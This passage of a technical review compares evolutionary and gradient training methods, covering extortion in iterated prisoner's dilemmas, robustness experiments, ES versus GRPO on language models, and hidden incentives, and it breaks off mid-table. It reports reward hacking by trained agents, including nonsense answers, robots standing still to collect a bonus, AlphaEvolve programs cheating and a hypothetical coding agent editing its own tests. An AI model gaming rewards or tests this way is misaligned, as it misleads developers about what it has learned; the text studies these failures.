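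The learner does best by always cooperating. The extortioner then cooperates in a share $v$ of rounds, where $v = \tfrac{11}{13}v + \tfrac{7}{26}(1-v)$, so $v = 7/11$. The learner earns an average of 3 × 7/11 = 21/11 per round, or about 1.9. The extortioner earns 21/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 41/11, or about 3.7. Their gains over mutual defection are 10/11 and 30/11, again a ratio of 1 to 3.

In Press and Dyson's simulations with an extortion factor of 5, the gradient learner reached this point every time, with final scores of about 1.59 for the learner and 3.94 for the extortioner. They did not prove that a gradient learner always does so. No other strategy would earn the learner more against this opponent. Refusing to cooperate could help the learner only if it led the extortioner to offer better terms, and a fixed extortioner cannot change its strategy.

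### Extortioners in a population

In a large population where everyone plays everyone else and higher scorers leave more copies, extortioners also meet each other. When two of them play, each enforces its own relation, so each player's gain must be three times the other's. This is possible only if both gains are zero, so both players earn 1.

Let a share $x$ of the population be extortioners and the rest unconditional cooperators. Their average scores are

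$$\text{extortioners: } x + \tfrac{41}{11}(1-x), \qquad \text{cooperators: } \tfrac{21}{11}x + 3(1-x)$$

The extortioners' lead is $(8-18x)/11$, where $x$ is their share of the population. It is zero at $x = 4/9$, or about 44%, so extortioners spread when they are rarer than that and decline when they are more common. At 44%, everyone averages about 2.5, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators.

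Extortioners cannot invade a population of tit-for-tat players. In a long game tit-for-tat earns the same as its opponent, and an extortioner and its opponent can earn the same only if both earn 1, so each earns 1 when they meet. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3 each. If tit-for-tat players make up a share $y$ of the population, they average $1+2y$ while extortioners average 1. Rare mistakes lower each player's score in a tit-for-tat pair to 2.25, because one mistake sets off a run of retaliation, but that is still well above 1.

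The two cases differ in their opponents as well as their training method, so they don't show that gradient training produces agents that others can exploit or that selection protects against this. If every member of a genetic algorithm's population played only the fixed extortioner, selection would also favour full cooperation, because full cooperators would score highest. Extortion fails in the mixed population because extortioners also play against their own copies.

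### What evolutionary analyses found

A strategy that outscores its opponents can still die out in a population, because it also plays against copies of itself. In *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything* (Adami and Hintze, 2012), a zero-determinant strategy that holds every opponent to a score of 2 plays against win-stay, lose-shift, which cooperates whenever both players made the same move in the last round. The zero-determinant player earns about 2.45 and its opponent earns 2. But zero-determinant players earn only 2 against each other, while win-stay, lose-shift players earn 3 against each other, and selection eliminates the zero-determinant strategy from any starting mixture. In simulations that started with 1,024 copies of the zero-determinant strategy and a 1% mutation rate per gene, the populations evolved over about 500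 generations towards a cooperative strategy that often cooperates even after mutual defection.

Extortion does not last, but it can help cooperation start. Hilbe and colleagues studied a version of the game in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. When only unconditional defectors and win-stay, lose-shift players were available, populations spent most of their time defecting. This changed when extortioners were added, because they earn exactly as much as defectors when the two meet. They can therefore replace defectors by chance, and win-stay, lose-shift players can then replace them. Tit-for-tat players can play the same role as extortioners. This happened both when mutations were very rare and at a mutation rate of 5%, provided the population was large enough.

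Selection favoured extortion itself only in populations of about ten or fewer, where outscoring a rival matters more than scoring well. Culling creates a similar incentive to sabotage rivals. Extortion can also succeed when the two players come from separate populations, because extortioners then never meet each other. Hilbe and colleagues simulated hosts playing against symbionts, the smaller organisms that live in them. When both evolved at the same speed, both ended up defecting. When the symbionts evolved 500 times faster, the hosts became extortioners and took more than 90% of the gains from cooperation. This closely resembles the case of a single learner facing a fixed extortioner, with the slow hosts as the extortioner and the symbionts adapting through selection.

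Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that larger populations favour generous strategies. A generous player accepts more than an equal share of any loss. If its score falls 1 point short of the payoff for mutual cooperation, its opponent's falls only $\chi$ short, where $\chi$ is between 0 and 1. When selection is weak, it favours no mutant over a generous zero-determinant strategy in a population of size $N$ if

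$$\chi \ge \frac{N+1}{2N-1}$$

The threshold is about 0.51 for 100 players and about 0.58 for ten, so a successful strategy cannot be too generous. For two players it is 1, which rules out generosity altogether.

Stewart and Plotkin also simulated evolution over all strategies that remember one round, with mutations so rare that each one spread or vanished before the next appeared. All but very small populations spent over 100 times longer near these robust generous strategies than chance would predict. At higher mutation rates, generous players sometimes did better than even win-stay, lose-shift. Generous players lose to defectors in direct matches, but not by much, and they do well against each other.

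All these results assume infinitely many rounds, or games long enough for average scores to settle. In short games the opening moves matter, and players have less time to reward or punish each other.

### Gradient learners with many partners

A population can also become cooperative without copying or culling. McAvoy, Mori and Plotkin (2021), in *Selfish optimization and collective learning in populations*, simulated 1,000 learners that each followed the gradient of their own payoff, using the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each learner started with a random strategy and adjusted it slightly after every repeated game, which averaged 10,000 rounds. In fixed pairs, most learners ended up defecting and the average payoff fell to slightly above 1. When the learners changed partners at random before every game, the average fell at first but then rose to 3, the payoff for full cooperation.

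Most learners in the mixed population drifted towards defection early on, but a few stayed close to tit-for-tat. Because tit-for-tat rewards cooperation, defectors who met one of these players had a reason to cooperate more, and they carried that change into games with others. This process depends on varied starting strategies, so changing partners does not help if everyone begins by always defecting. Changing partners can also do harm, as in the battle of the sexes, where two players want to coordinate but prefer different outcomes. In that game, fixed pairs came close to the best average payoff, but the mixed population did not.

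Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, found that learning rates can also affect whether a population cooperates. Their 2,500 learners took gradient steps at the same time, each against the whole population. With equal learning rates they ended up always defecting, but with varied rates they settled on generous tit-for-tat, which returns cooperation and forgives some defections.

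Suppose that in this model cooperating lowers a learner's payoff by $c$ and raises its partner's by $b$, and that the partner's chance of cooperating is higher by $r$ after the learner cooperates than after it defects. The learner then gains from cooperating more only if $br$ is greater than $c$, or equivalently if $r$ is greater than $c/b$. Early in training most partners fall below this threshold, and fast learners move towards defection. Slow learners that began with a strong tendency to reciprocate keep much of it, and later make cooperation worthwhile for the rest. With 1,000 learners the outcome was nearly always the same for given settings, but with ten it was mixed. Adding a little noise to the updates of equally fast learners also led to cooperation in a population, but not in an isolated pair.

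In both studies, the populations became cooperative because their members differed and met many partners. Copying successful agents could have made cooperation less likely by removing those differences. Wolfe and Plotkin point out that when players copy successful strategies from a short list and mutations are rare, populations cycle between cooperation and defection instead of settling.

Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2026), in *Sociodynamics of Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 200,000 reinforcement learners paired at random. Some populations used ordinary policy gradients, and others used LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which each agent also takes into account how its opponent's next gradient step will respond to it. LOLA promoted cooperation in the Stag Hunt, where two hunters must cooperate to catch a stag but either can catch a hare alone. It delayed cooperation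 in Hawk-Dove, a contest over food, and made strategies less diverse in rock-paper-scissors. An earlier version, *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (2024), explains that agents play only one round with each partner, so these simulations do not test reciprocity, and the repeated prisoner's dilemma is left for future work with this method.

### Selection among learning rules

Selection can also act on how agents learn. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2021) compared two learning rules in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*. Under both rules, a player tries small random changes to its strategy. A selfish learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. A fairness-minded learner usually keeps changes that raise the pair's total payoff, but as the gap between the two players' payoffs grows, it increasingly favours changes that narrow the gap.

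When cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised its partner's by 2, only about 6% of pairs of selfish learners reached mutual cooperation. When a fairness-minded learner replaced one of the two, most pairs cooperated. The fairness-minded learner begins to cooperate under certain conditions, which gives its selfish partner a reason to cooperate too. It needs to care about both the total payoff and equality. A learner that cared only about the total was easy to exploit, and one that cared only about equality often settled for equally low payoffs.

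McAvoy and colleagues then applied selection to the learning rules, based on each player's own payoff. When selection took place after fewer than about 20 learning steps, selfish learning took over. After about 60 steps, fairness-minded learning took over even from a tiny initial share. In between, the more common rule tended to win. Selection on individual payoff can therefore favour agents whose learning pursues a different goal, if they have enough time to learn first. Population-based training also selects among agents that are themselves learning, so the time between rounds of selection might affect which dispositions it favours. The result does not hold in every game, because selfish learning could survive in some games where selfish pairs already reached a high total payoff, even if they shared it unequally.

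People do not always respond to extortion as a gradient learner does. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played against computer programs. Always cooperating would have earned people the most against both the extortionate and the generous programs. By the last three rounds, people cooperated 85.4% of the time with the strongly generous program but only 33.3% with the strongly extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing against a computer, which suggests fairness mattered to them mainly when they thought the other player was a person.

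### Limits of the models

Most of these models have only two actions, and the experimenters decide in advance which one counts as cooperation. AI agents usually have many more options, and it may be unclear which are cooperative.

Most of the strategies also depend only on the last round. Press and Dyson's result about longer memories concerns a match between two given players, whereas a strategy's success in a population also depends on how well it does against its own copies. Stewart and Plotkin show that their generous strategies also resist invaders with longer memories. Wolfe and Plotkin's learners, which respond only to the partner's last move, have no such guarantee. The choice of competitors matters too. In *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma strategies*, Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024) ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies, and no single strategy did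 well in all the settings.

The population models mostly assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. If copies stay near their parents, extortioners meet each other more often and do even worse. Zero-determinant players do better if they can recognise each other. Adami and Hintze considered players that cooperate with anyone carrying the same tag and use their usual zero-determinant strategy against everyone else. Against unconditional defectors, these players take over once they make up more than 20% of the population. Adami and Hintze expect the advantage to be temporary, because opponents can evolve to copy the tag or defeat the recognition in some other way.

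## Experiments that train the same model by both methods

Neural networks are too complex to analyse on paper, unlike strategies for repeated games. To see how a training method shapes a network's behaviour, researchers instead train the same network on the same task in two ways and compare the results. Most of these experiments compare gradient training with evolution strategies (ES), which score randomly perturbed copies of one network and shift its parameters towards those of the better copies. They provide good evidence about the effects of parameter noise, but much less about the effects of copying successful agents and removing unsuccessful ones.

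Many of the experiments concern robustness. A robust agent might keep working when someone changes its parameters, when something disturbs its actions, or when its environment differs from the one it trained in. It might also do the intended task even though its reward has a loophole. An agent can be robust in one of these ways without being robust in the others.

### Changed parameters

Lehman and colleagues trained networks to make a simulated humanoid walk, some with ES, some with a genetic algorithm, and some with TRPO (trust region policy optimization), a gradient method that preceded PPO. They picked networks that scored about 6,000, which counts as competent walking. They then made 1,000 randomly altered copies of each network, ran every copy 100 times, and divided the median copy's score by the original's. A ratio of 0.5 means the typical altered copy scores half as much as the original.

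The ES networks kept the largest share of their score, and the difference was statistically significant with ten networks per method. The genetic algorithm ranked last, below TRPO, although it alters parameters at random in every generation and TRPO never does. The genetic algorithm's mutations were about one-ninth the size of the ES perturbations, because larger ones ruined too many offspring. But its networks did worse than TRPO's even when Lehman and colleagues tested them with noise as small as those mutations.

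So copying and culling did not make these networks robust. This fits the theory because only ES optimises the average score of the perturbed copies, and mutations this small may do too little damage for survival of the flattest to have much effect.

*Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics* (Midler and Pan Vazquez, 2025) reports a much smaller experiment, in which two networks with perfect scores produced different outputs. Midler and Pan Vazquez trained a network to balance a pole on a moving platform, once with a genetic algorithm and once by gradient. Both versions kept the pole up for the full 1,000 steps in all 50 test episodes. Midler and Pan Vazquez then fed each version 10,000 random combinations of positions, speeds and angles. The direction of the push, left or right, matched far more often than chance, but the overall distributions of outputs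 differed clearly. The share of outputs below a given value differed by up to about 12.5 percentage points between the two versions.

Many of those random states rarely occur while a pole is upright, so training did little to shape how either network responds to them. The statistics also compare states and episodes instead of repeated training runs, so two gradient-trained networks with different random seeds might differ just as much.

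### Disturbed actions

Milano and Nolfi compared ES with PPO on several tasks, including two Atari games. In Centipede the player shoots at a creature coming down the screen, and in Breakout the player moves a bat to keep a ball in play. In both games the ES agents moved to one spot and stayed there. This strategy worked very well in Centipede, where ES outscored PPO. It was mediocre in Breakout, but ES failed to find a better one. The PPO agents learned to meet the ball from many positions and scored higher.

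The difference makes sense given where each method adds noise. PPO adds noise to the agent's actions, so during training the agent can't hold a precise position for long. If it had a 5% chance of moving away at each step, it would stay put for 100 steps less than 1% of the time. It therefore has to learn to recover from wherever it ends up. An ES copy has no such noise in its actions, so if it stops in a good position, it stays there.

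Milano and Nolfi tested part of this explanation by adding noise to the actions of ES agents in three simulated walking tasks. The agents learned to tolerate a tiny amount, which improved performance in two tasks and made no significant difference in the third. When the noise was as large as PPO's usually is early in training, ES did worse in all three. An agent can therefore learn to tolerate noise in its actions without a policy gradient, but ES could learn only with much less noise than PPO.

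### A bonus for staying upright

Many simulated walking tasks reward a robot for moving forward and add a bonus for staying upright, because the designers expect a robot that can balance to learn to walk more easily. In two of Milano and Nolfi's tasks, Hopper and Walker2D, the ES agents trained with the bonus learned to stand still and collect it, which is a simple case of reward hacking. Without the bonus, they learned to walk.

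PPO agents, by contrast, did better with the bonus. Without it they fell over after a few steps. Milano and Nolfi argue that PPO needs the extra guidance because strong noise disturbs every movement, which makes walking harder to discover. The same noise probably makes standing still less rewarding, because a robot whose joints jerk at random can't keep its balance by holding one pose.

Two other gradient methods, TD3 and SAC, responded to the bonus differently from PPO and from each other, so the difference between ES and PPO does not extend to gradient methods in general. SAC, for example, usually learned to walk without the bonus. In a third task, walking over rough ground, agents trained by every method learned to walk without the bonus and travelled less far when trained with it. The PPO networks in the walking tasks were also larger than the ES networks, which might explain some of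 the difference. In the Atari games, both methods used the same standard network design.

### Random starting conditions

In Milano and Nolfi's experiment with Slime Volley, a two-player game with a net, one player learned while the other followed a fixed policy. Each episode began with a ball launched at a random angle and speed, and the launch affected a beginner's results more than skill did. PPO quickly produced effective players, but ES failed to do so.

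Suppose one perturbed copy would score 1 and another 0 after an average launch, but an unlucky launch lowers the score by 3 and a lucky one raises it by 3. If the better copy gets the unlucky launch and the other gets the lucky one, they score −2 and 3, and ES moves the parameters towards the worse copy. PPO's value function learns to predict −3 after the unlucky launch and 3 after the lucky one. Subtracting these predictions from the scores gives advantages of 1 and 0, which are in the right order.

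ES learned to play when Milano and Nolfi made every second launch the mirror image of the one before, to even out luck. It did better still when both members of each pair of opposite perturbations faced the same launches. In the example, two unlucky launches would then give scores of −2 and −3, again in the right order.

So ES could handle varied launches once it compared copies fairly. These results are about learning under varied conditions, which is slightly different from coping with new conditions after training. Milano and Nolfi did not test equally skilled ES and PPO players on launches unlike any in their training.

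### Arithmetic with language models

Language models allow a cleaner comparison, because both methods can start from the same pretrained parameters. Luck is also less of a problem, because GRPO compares several answers to the same question and the ES experiments below score the perturbed copies on a shared set of questions.

Qiu and colleagues trained seven models, ranging from 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, such as making 950 from 100, 50, 6 and 3 as 100 × (6 + 3) + 50. ES did best on all seven, raising accuracy by an average of 36.4 percentage points, compared with 17.9 for PPO and about 21 for GRPO. The smallest model's accuracy rose from 0.1% to 14.4% with ES but only to 0.5% with GRPO.

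A model that weak is hard to train with GRPO. If the model solves one puzzle in a thousand, a group of 30 answers will include a correct one only about 3% of the time. In the other groups every answer is equally wrong, so GRPO can at most reward better formatting. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES avoids this problem because a perturbed copy of the model may be better at the puzzle than the original.

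However, *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (Abdi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports much stronger results for GRPO than Qiu and colleagues found. On the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, ES scored about the same in both studies (16.8% and 15.2%), but GRPO's best score was 14.5% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 37.6% in the 2026 paper. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, ES scored 37.3% in Qiu and colleagues' study and 53.0% in the 2026 paper, while GRPO scored 14.8% and 56.4%. Qiu and colleagues' GRPO runs seem to have been weak, despite their search for good settings.

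Abdi and colleagues also tried three other sets of mathematics problems. GRPO scored higher in seven of the eight comparisons across both models and all four tasks, usually by 3 or 4 points. These results weaken the claim that ES is much more accurate, but near-equal accuracy makes dispositions easier to study.

### The conciseness experiment

The main evidence that ES resists reward hacking in language models comes from another experiment by Qiu and colleagues. They trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers, with the reward

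$$R = -\,|\,\text{length of the answer} - \text{length of the shortest correct answer}\,|$$

There were only two training prompts. One asked for 3 + 5, and the other asked whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds (the expected answer was "No"). The reward depends only on length, so "8", "7" and "%" all earn the maximum for the sum.

Each method generated 30 answers per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds, and Qiu and colleagues repeated every run with four random seeds. They then tested the models on eight other short questions, such as what the capital of France is. They also measured each model's KL divergence from the original model, assuming that a model that moves far from its starting behaviour is likely to lose abilities. Only some of the GRPO runs had a KL penalty.

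| Method | KL penalty | Reward (higher is better) | KL divergence | Reward hacking in some runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0 | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Yes |
| GRPO | 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES, noise 0.001 | None | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
| ES, noise 0.0015 | None | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

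The figures are averages and standard deviations across runs, excluding runs in which the model hacked the reward. In those runs, GRPO models answered with short strings of nonsense symbols. A strong enough KL penalty stopped this, presumably because the original model would almost never write such strings. ES reached similar rewards without the penalty, stayed closer to the original model, and varied much less from run to run.

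Qiu and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that GRPO samples every word at random, which gives it many chances to produce a hack. Two prompts with 30 answers each over 1,000 rounds make 60,000 answers. If the model initially produced a nonsense symbol once in a thousand answers, the symbol would appear dozens of times and GRPO would reinforce it. The ES copies always output their most probable next word, so a symbol could appear only if a perturbation made it the most probable.

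Their other explanation is that ES rewards a solution only if most of its perturbed copies also score well. Suppose honest short answers average 0.9 across the copies. A hack scores 1, but only 60% of the copies still produce it, and the rest score 0.5. The hack then averages 0.8, so ES favours the honest answers. If 95% of the copies produced the hack, it would average 0.975 and ES would favour it instead.

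If this second explanation is right, ES avoids only fragile hacks. Standing still to collect an upright bonus may not be fragile, because many slightly different robots can do it. If so, the two experiments are consistent, and ES has no general resistance to reward hacking. Qiu and colleagues say there is still no direct evidence for their account of how noise smooths the reward.

One task provides only limited support for the broader claim. The experiment tested ES at three noise levels with four seeds each, and none of the 12 runs produced a hack. That result is statistically compatible with a true hack rate of up to about 22%. More seeds would narrow this range, but they would not show what happens with other loopholes. For instance, a coding agent that can edit its own tests has a hack that requires planning and works reliably once learned.

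### Forgetting

A low KL divergence on eight short questions also does not show that a model has kept its other abilities. Abdi and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown and kept testing it on HellaSwag, a set of questions about how everyday situations continue. ES had nearly reached its best Countdown score after about 200 rounds, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady, though a small KL penalty might have helped. HellaSwag is also only one test of earlier abilities.

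In *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) removed the penalty. They trained Qwen3-4B, a model with about 4 billion parameters, on four tasks: Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about a passage. When they trained on one task at a time, 100 rounds of ES gave about the same accuracy as GRPO on Countdown (75.1% against 74.5%) and BoolQ (87.2% against 86.6%). ES did better on mathematics and worse on chemistry. With 300 rounds, ES did better on all four.

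They then trained the model on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 rounds of ES per task, and measured what else had changed.

| After all four tasks | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU), change in points | −3.7 | +0.8 |
| Following instructions (IFEval), change in points | +2.2 | −1.3 |
| Length of the total parameter change | 173.00 | 1.84 |
| Share of parameters that barely changed | 2.1% | 87.7% |
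| KL drift on other tasks, relative to the task in training | 0.53 | 0.23 |

The model trained with ES lost general knowledge at every stage but followed instructions better than the one trained with GRPO, so ES did not simply damage the model. ES training on the first two tasks also raised chemistry accuracy from about 64% to 69% before any chemistry training, while GRPO training did not. The drift figures in the last row are averages over three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.41 for ES, so the size of the difference in drift between the two methods is quite uncertain.

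Performance on some earlier tasks also declined. Under ES, Countdown accuracy fell from about 75% after the first task to 65% after the last, while under GRPO it rose from 69% to 71%. The difference was larger in a single run with a Llama model, where accuracy fell from 37.4% to 20.3% under ES and rose slightly under GRPO.

On Countdown itself, ES changed the model's output probabilities less than GRPO did, much as Qiu and colleagues found in the conciseness experiment. But mathematics training changed the model's chemistry answers far more under ES, with a median KL divergence of 0.31, compared with 0.01 under GRPO. The low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment therefore may not extend to other tasks, and a developer who checked only the trained task would miss larger changes elsewhere.

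### Why the parameters move so far

Hoy and colleagues explain most of the movement as a random walk. In their version of the ES update, each round changes the parameters by $(\alpha/N)\sum_i Z_i\varepsilon_i$, with $\alpha$ and $\varepsilon_i$ as before. Here $N$ is the number of perturbed copies, and the rescaled scores $Z_i$ have mean 0 and variance 1. Consider a parameter that has no effect on the score. Its average change is zero, but in any one round the perturbations don't cancel exactly. Because the squares of the $Z_i$ add up to $N$, the variance of the change is $\alpha^2N/N^2=\alpha^2/N$. Variances add over $T$ rounds, and squared changes add over $d$ parameters, so the expected squared length of the total change is

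$$\mathrm{E}\,\|\theta_T-\theta_0\|^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

With $\alpha=0.00075$, 100 rounds, 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the right-hand side is 7,500. Its square root is 86.6, close to the 87.28 that Hoy and colleagues measured. The formula also fits the later stages closely.

| Rounds | Predicted length | Measured length under ES | Measured length under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
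| 100 | 86.6 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.5 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.0 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.2 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The prediction uses no information about the tasks, so nearly all of the movement under ES is noise unrelated to what the model is learning. For a reward that changes linearly with the parameters, Hoy and colleagues calculate that the part of each step along the gradient makes up at most about 8 billionths of the step's squared length with these settings.

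ES still learns because the useful part of each step points in a similar direction. Its total therefore grows in proportion to the number of rounds, while the total of the random part grows only with the square root of that number. Most of the random part also doesn't harm performance on the trained task. When Hoy and colleagues blended the ES and GRPO models in different proportions, accuracy never dropped sharply, even though the two models' parameter changes were almost perpendicular.

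The size of the perturbations also helps explain why the trained task survives. Each perturbation applied to a copy in these runs had a length of about $0.0015\times\sqrt{4\times10^9}\approx95$, slightly more than the total drift of 87 after 100 rounds. ES favours parameters that still do the trained task after a random change of that size. But it did not score the copies on general knowledge, so it could not favour parameters that would preserve that knowledge.

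### Whether drift causes the forgetting

Abdi and colleagues attribute the forgetting to large changes spread over nearly all the parameters, and Hoy and colleagues broadly agree. When Hoy and colleagues moved the final model further along the ES direction, its general abilities declined about as much as along a random direction. Moving the same distance along the GRPO direction did more damage, but GRPO training had moved the parameters only about a hundredth as far as ES had.

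In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue instead that large parameter movement need not cause forgetting. They found that a small subset of larger parameter changes accounts for what ES learns on a task, and that the many small ones contribute little. Under suitable training settings, ES also largely preserved abilities outside the task. They conclude that overfitting to small training sets better explains the earlier results. Both earlier studies used only 200 training examples per task.

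Overfitting might well explain part of the forgetting that Abdi and colleagues saw, since it continued after ES had stopped improving on Countdown. It fits the other study less well, because Hoy and colleagues report no overfitting in their single-task runs. GRPO also used the same 200 examples without the same loss of general knowledge, so an explanation based on overfitting would still have to show why ES overfits more.

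Increasing the number of perturbed copies from 30 to 3,000, with the same training examples, would help show whether drift or overfitting causes the forgetting. The random-walk formula predicts that this change would cut the drift from 87 to 8.7. If the forgetting disappeared, drift would be the likely cause, and if it stayed, overfitting would be more plausible. The experiment would also show whether forgetting occurs with ES in general or only with very few copies.

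### Larger populations

Running thousands of copies of a large model is expensive because each copy needs its own perturbation of every parameter. Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, introduced a cheaper method called EGGROLL. A language model stores most of its parameters in large matrices. EGGROLL perturbs each matrix with the product of two thin matrices,

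$$E=\frac{1}{\sqrt r}AB^{\top}$$

where $r$, the width of $A$ and $B$, can be as small as 1. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a full perturbation needs about 16.8 million random numbers, while the version with $r=1$ needs 8,192. For models with billions of parameters, this made training with large populations about a hundred times faster. Sarkar and colleagues used as many as 1,048,576 copies when they trained a small language model from scratch. On reasoning tasks, EGGROLL was competitive with GRPO.

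They also prove how quickly the noise must shrink, as the number of parameters grows, for ES to approach the ordinary gradient. As it does, ES loses its preference for flat regions. A developer who scales up with EGGROLL and very small noise could therefore end up with a model very different from the ones in the small-population experiments.

Kaya and Hashemi (2026), in *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, point out that EGGROLL's perturbations are not spread equally in all directions, so its average update is not exactly the gradient of the smoothed score. They construct an artificial example in which the average update pushes the parameters away from a local optimum. The discrepancy vanishes when the score is a quadratic function of the parameters, and shrinks as the noise gets smaller or $r$ gets larger. Their improved version, LOO-ROLL, raised accuracy on school mathematics problems by 2.9 to 14.1 points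 over EGGROLL in the same training time, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. These results measure accuracy, so they don't show whether EGGROLL's models are robust in the way that Lehman and colleagues' walkers were.

### Variety of answers

Another difference shows up when a model answers the same question many times. Pass@K is the chance that at least one of K answers is correct. A model that always solves half the problems in a test and never solves the rest has a Pass@1 and Pass@16 of 50%. A model that solves each problem 40% of the time has a lower Pass@1, 40%, but a Pass@16 of almost 100%.

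Ba and colleagues compared ES and GRPO with about the same computation, using 32 perturbed copies for ES and 8 answers per question for GRPO. GRPO raised average Pass@1 more than ES did, but ES had higher average Pass@16 and Pass@32. In the easier of two settings, GRPO fell below the original model on both of these measures in 15 of 18 comparisons. In one run that they tracked, the randomness of the model's word choices also dropped sharply under GRPO but barely changed under ES.

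GRPO's narrowing is not surprising, because a plain policy gradient strengthens common good answers faster than rare ones. For ES, Ba and colleagues point to the differences between perturbed copies. If one copy solves a problem 80% of the time and another never does, asking each once gives at least one correct answer 80% of the time, while asking a single model with their average success rate of 40% twice does so only 64% of the time. This advantage comes from using several different copies, but developers normally keep only the model at the centre of the population. Ba and colleagues prove that this central model also improves, but their proof requires extra conditions.

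GRPO may therefore make a model's dispositions more predictable, while ES leaves more of its original range of behaviour in place. That range could include rare correct answers and also rare unwanted ones, which Pass@K does not measure.

### Few tests of honesty or safety

Since the conciseness experiment, published comparisons of ES and gradient training have mostly measured accuracy, forgetting and variety. Tests of the two methods on reward hacking, honesty or other safety-related behaviour in language models seem to be very rare.

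The closest work on honesty is *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026), which uses ES to train models to judge their own knowledge. The reward depends on both the model's direct answer and its "meta answer" about what it knows. ES suits this because it can run a perturbed copy of the model through several situations and give it one joint score. A policy gradient could in principle also give both outputs a shared reward, so a comparison of the two methods on this task would be useful.

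There is more evidence of reward hacking in evolutionary systems that do not train a network's parameters. One example is AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs using mutations written by language models. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people using it for mathematics, describes reward hacking as a frequent failure. An AI critic looked for common loopholes before each run, but hacks still emerged. One user found that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating."

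Unlike ES, AlphaEvolve keeps and modifies whole programs, so a hack needs to work only in the program that contains it. A language model writes its mutations and can produce an ingenious hack in one step, which random noise is unlikely to do. AlphaEvolve is therefore weak evidence about ES, but good evidence against the idea that evolutionary methods in general avoid reward hacking.

### The robustness each method gives

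The experiments suggest that agents become robust mainly to the disturbances they meet in training.

| What changes | ES | Gradient training |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | More robust on the trained task, at least with fairly large noise | Less robust in the humanoid experiment, though more so than a genetic algorithm |
| Actions | Robust only to small disturbances, if training includes them | PPO agents learn to tolerate large disturbances |
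| Environment | Learns poorly when luck dominates, unless copies face the same conditions | PPO learns better, because its value function allows for luck |
| A reward with a loophole | Avoided nonsense answers, but stood still for an upright bonus | GRPO sometimes wrote nonsense without a strong enough KL penalty; PPO benefited from the upright bonus |

Robustness to parameter changes might bring other kinds of robustness, but there is little evidence that it does. Lehman and colleagues speculated that a network that tolerates altered parameters might also cope better with a noisy environment or a new opponent. Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES-trained language models should be harder to attack and less likely to lose their training in later fine-tuning. Neither group tested these ideas. The sequential experiments by Hoy and colleagues give some reason to doubt the one about fine-tuning,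 since ES-trained models lost some of their Countdown skill when trained on other tasks, also with ES. A fairer test would be to train one model with ES and another with GRPO, then fine-tune both in the same way.

The reward row is the least settled, because the outcome in both experiments depended on details such as the size of the noise, the presence of a KL penalty and how easily an agent could keep up the hack. Closing the loophole is likely to matter more to a developer than choosing between ES and GRPO.

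## Experiments that add selection to gradient-trained agents

A more direct way to test copying and culling is to add selection between agents that already learn by gradient, while keeping their reward and learning rule the same. Population-based training (PBT) makes this fairly easy, because an experimenter can switch its periodic copying on or off and leave everything else running.

The results seem to conflict at first. In some experiments, selection leads agents to give up reward now for more reward later, while in others it favours quick gains at the expense of later performance.

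### Hidden incentives

A news site might judge its recommender by how accurately it predicts what users will click. The recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by changing its users, for example by driving away those who are hard to predict. Krueger and colleagues call it "auto-induced distributional shift" when an algorithm changes its own inputs.

Krueger and colleagues say a learner has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour would improve its score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given plenty of capacity and training, would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. A recommender that learns only from the current click has a hidden incentive to change its users, because its updates never account for the effect on later clicks. Developers may depend on these incentives staying hidden without realising it. Krueger and colleagues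 asked whether adding population-based training (PBT) could reveal such an incentive without changing the reward.

### Two small tests

In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers at every step. Both have an average of zero and the loss is the squared error, so predicting 0 for both minimises the expected loss at that step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other number will be exactly zero at the next step. Raising the prediction from 0 to just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss but, if the other number normally has a variance of 1, removes 1 from the expected loss at the next step. Gradient descent on the current loss does not account for that later reduction, so the prediction stays near zero.

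The other test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the agent plays against its own previous action.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
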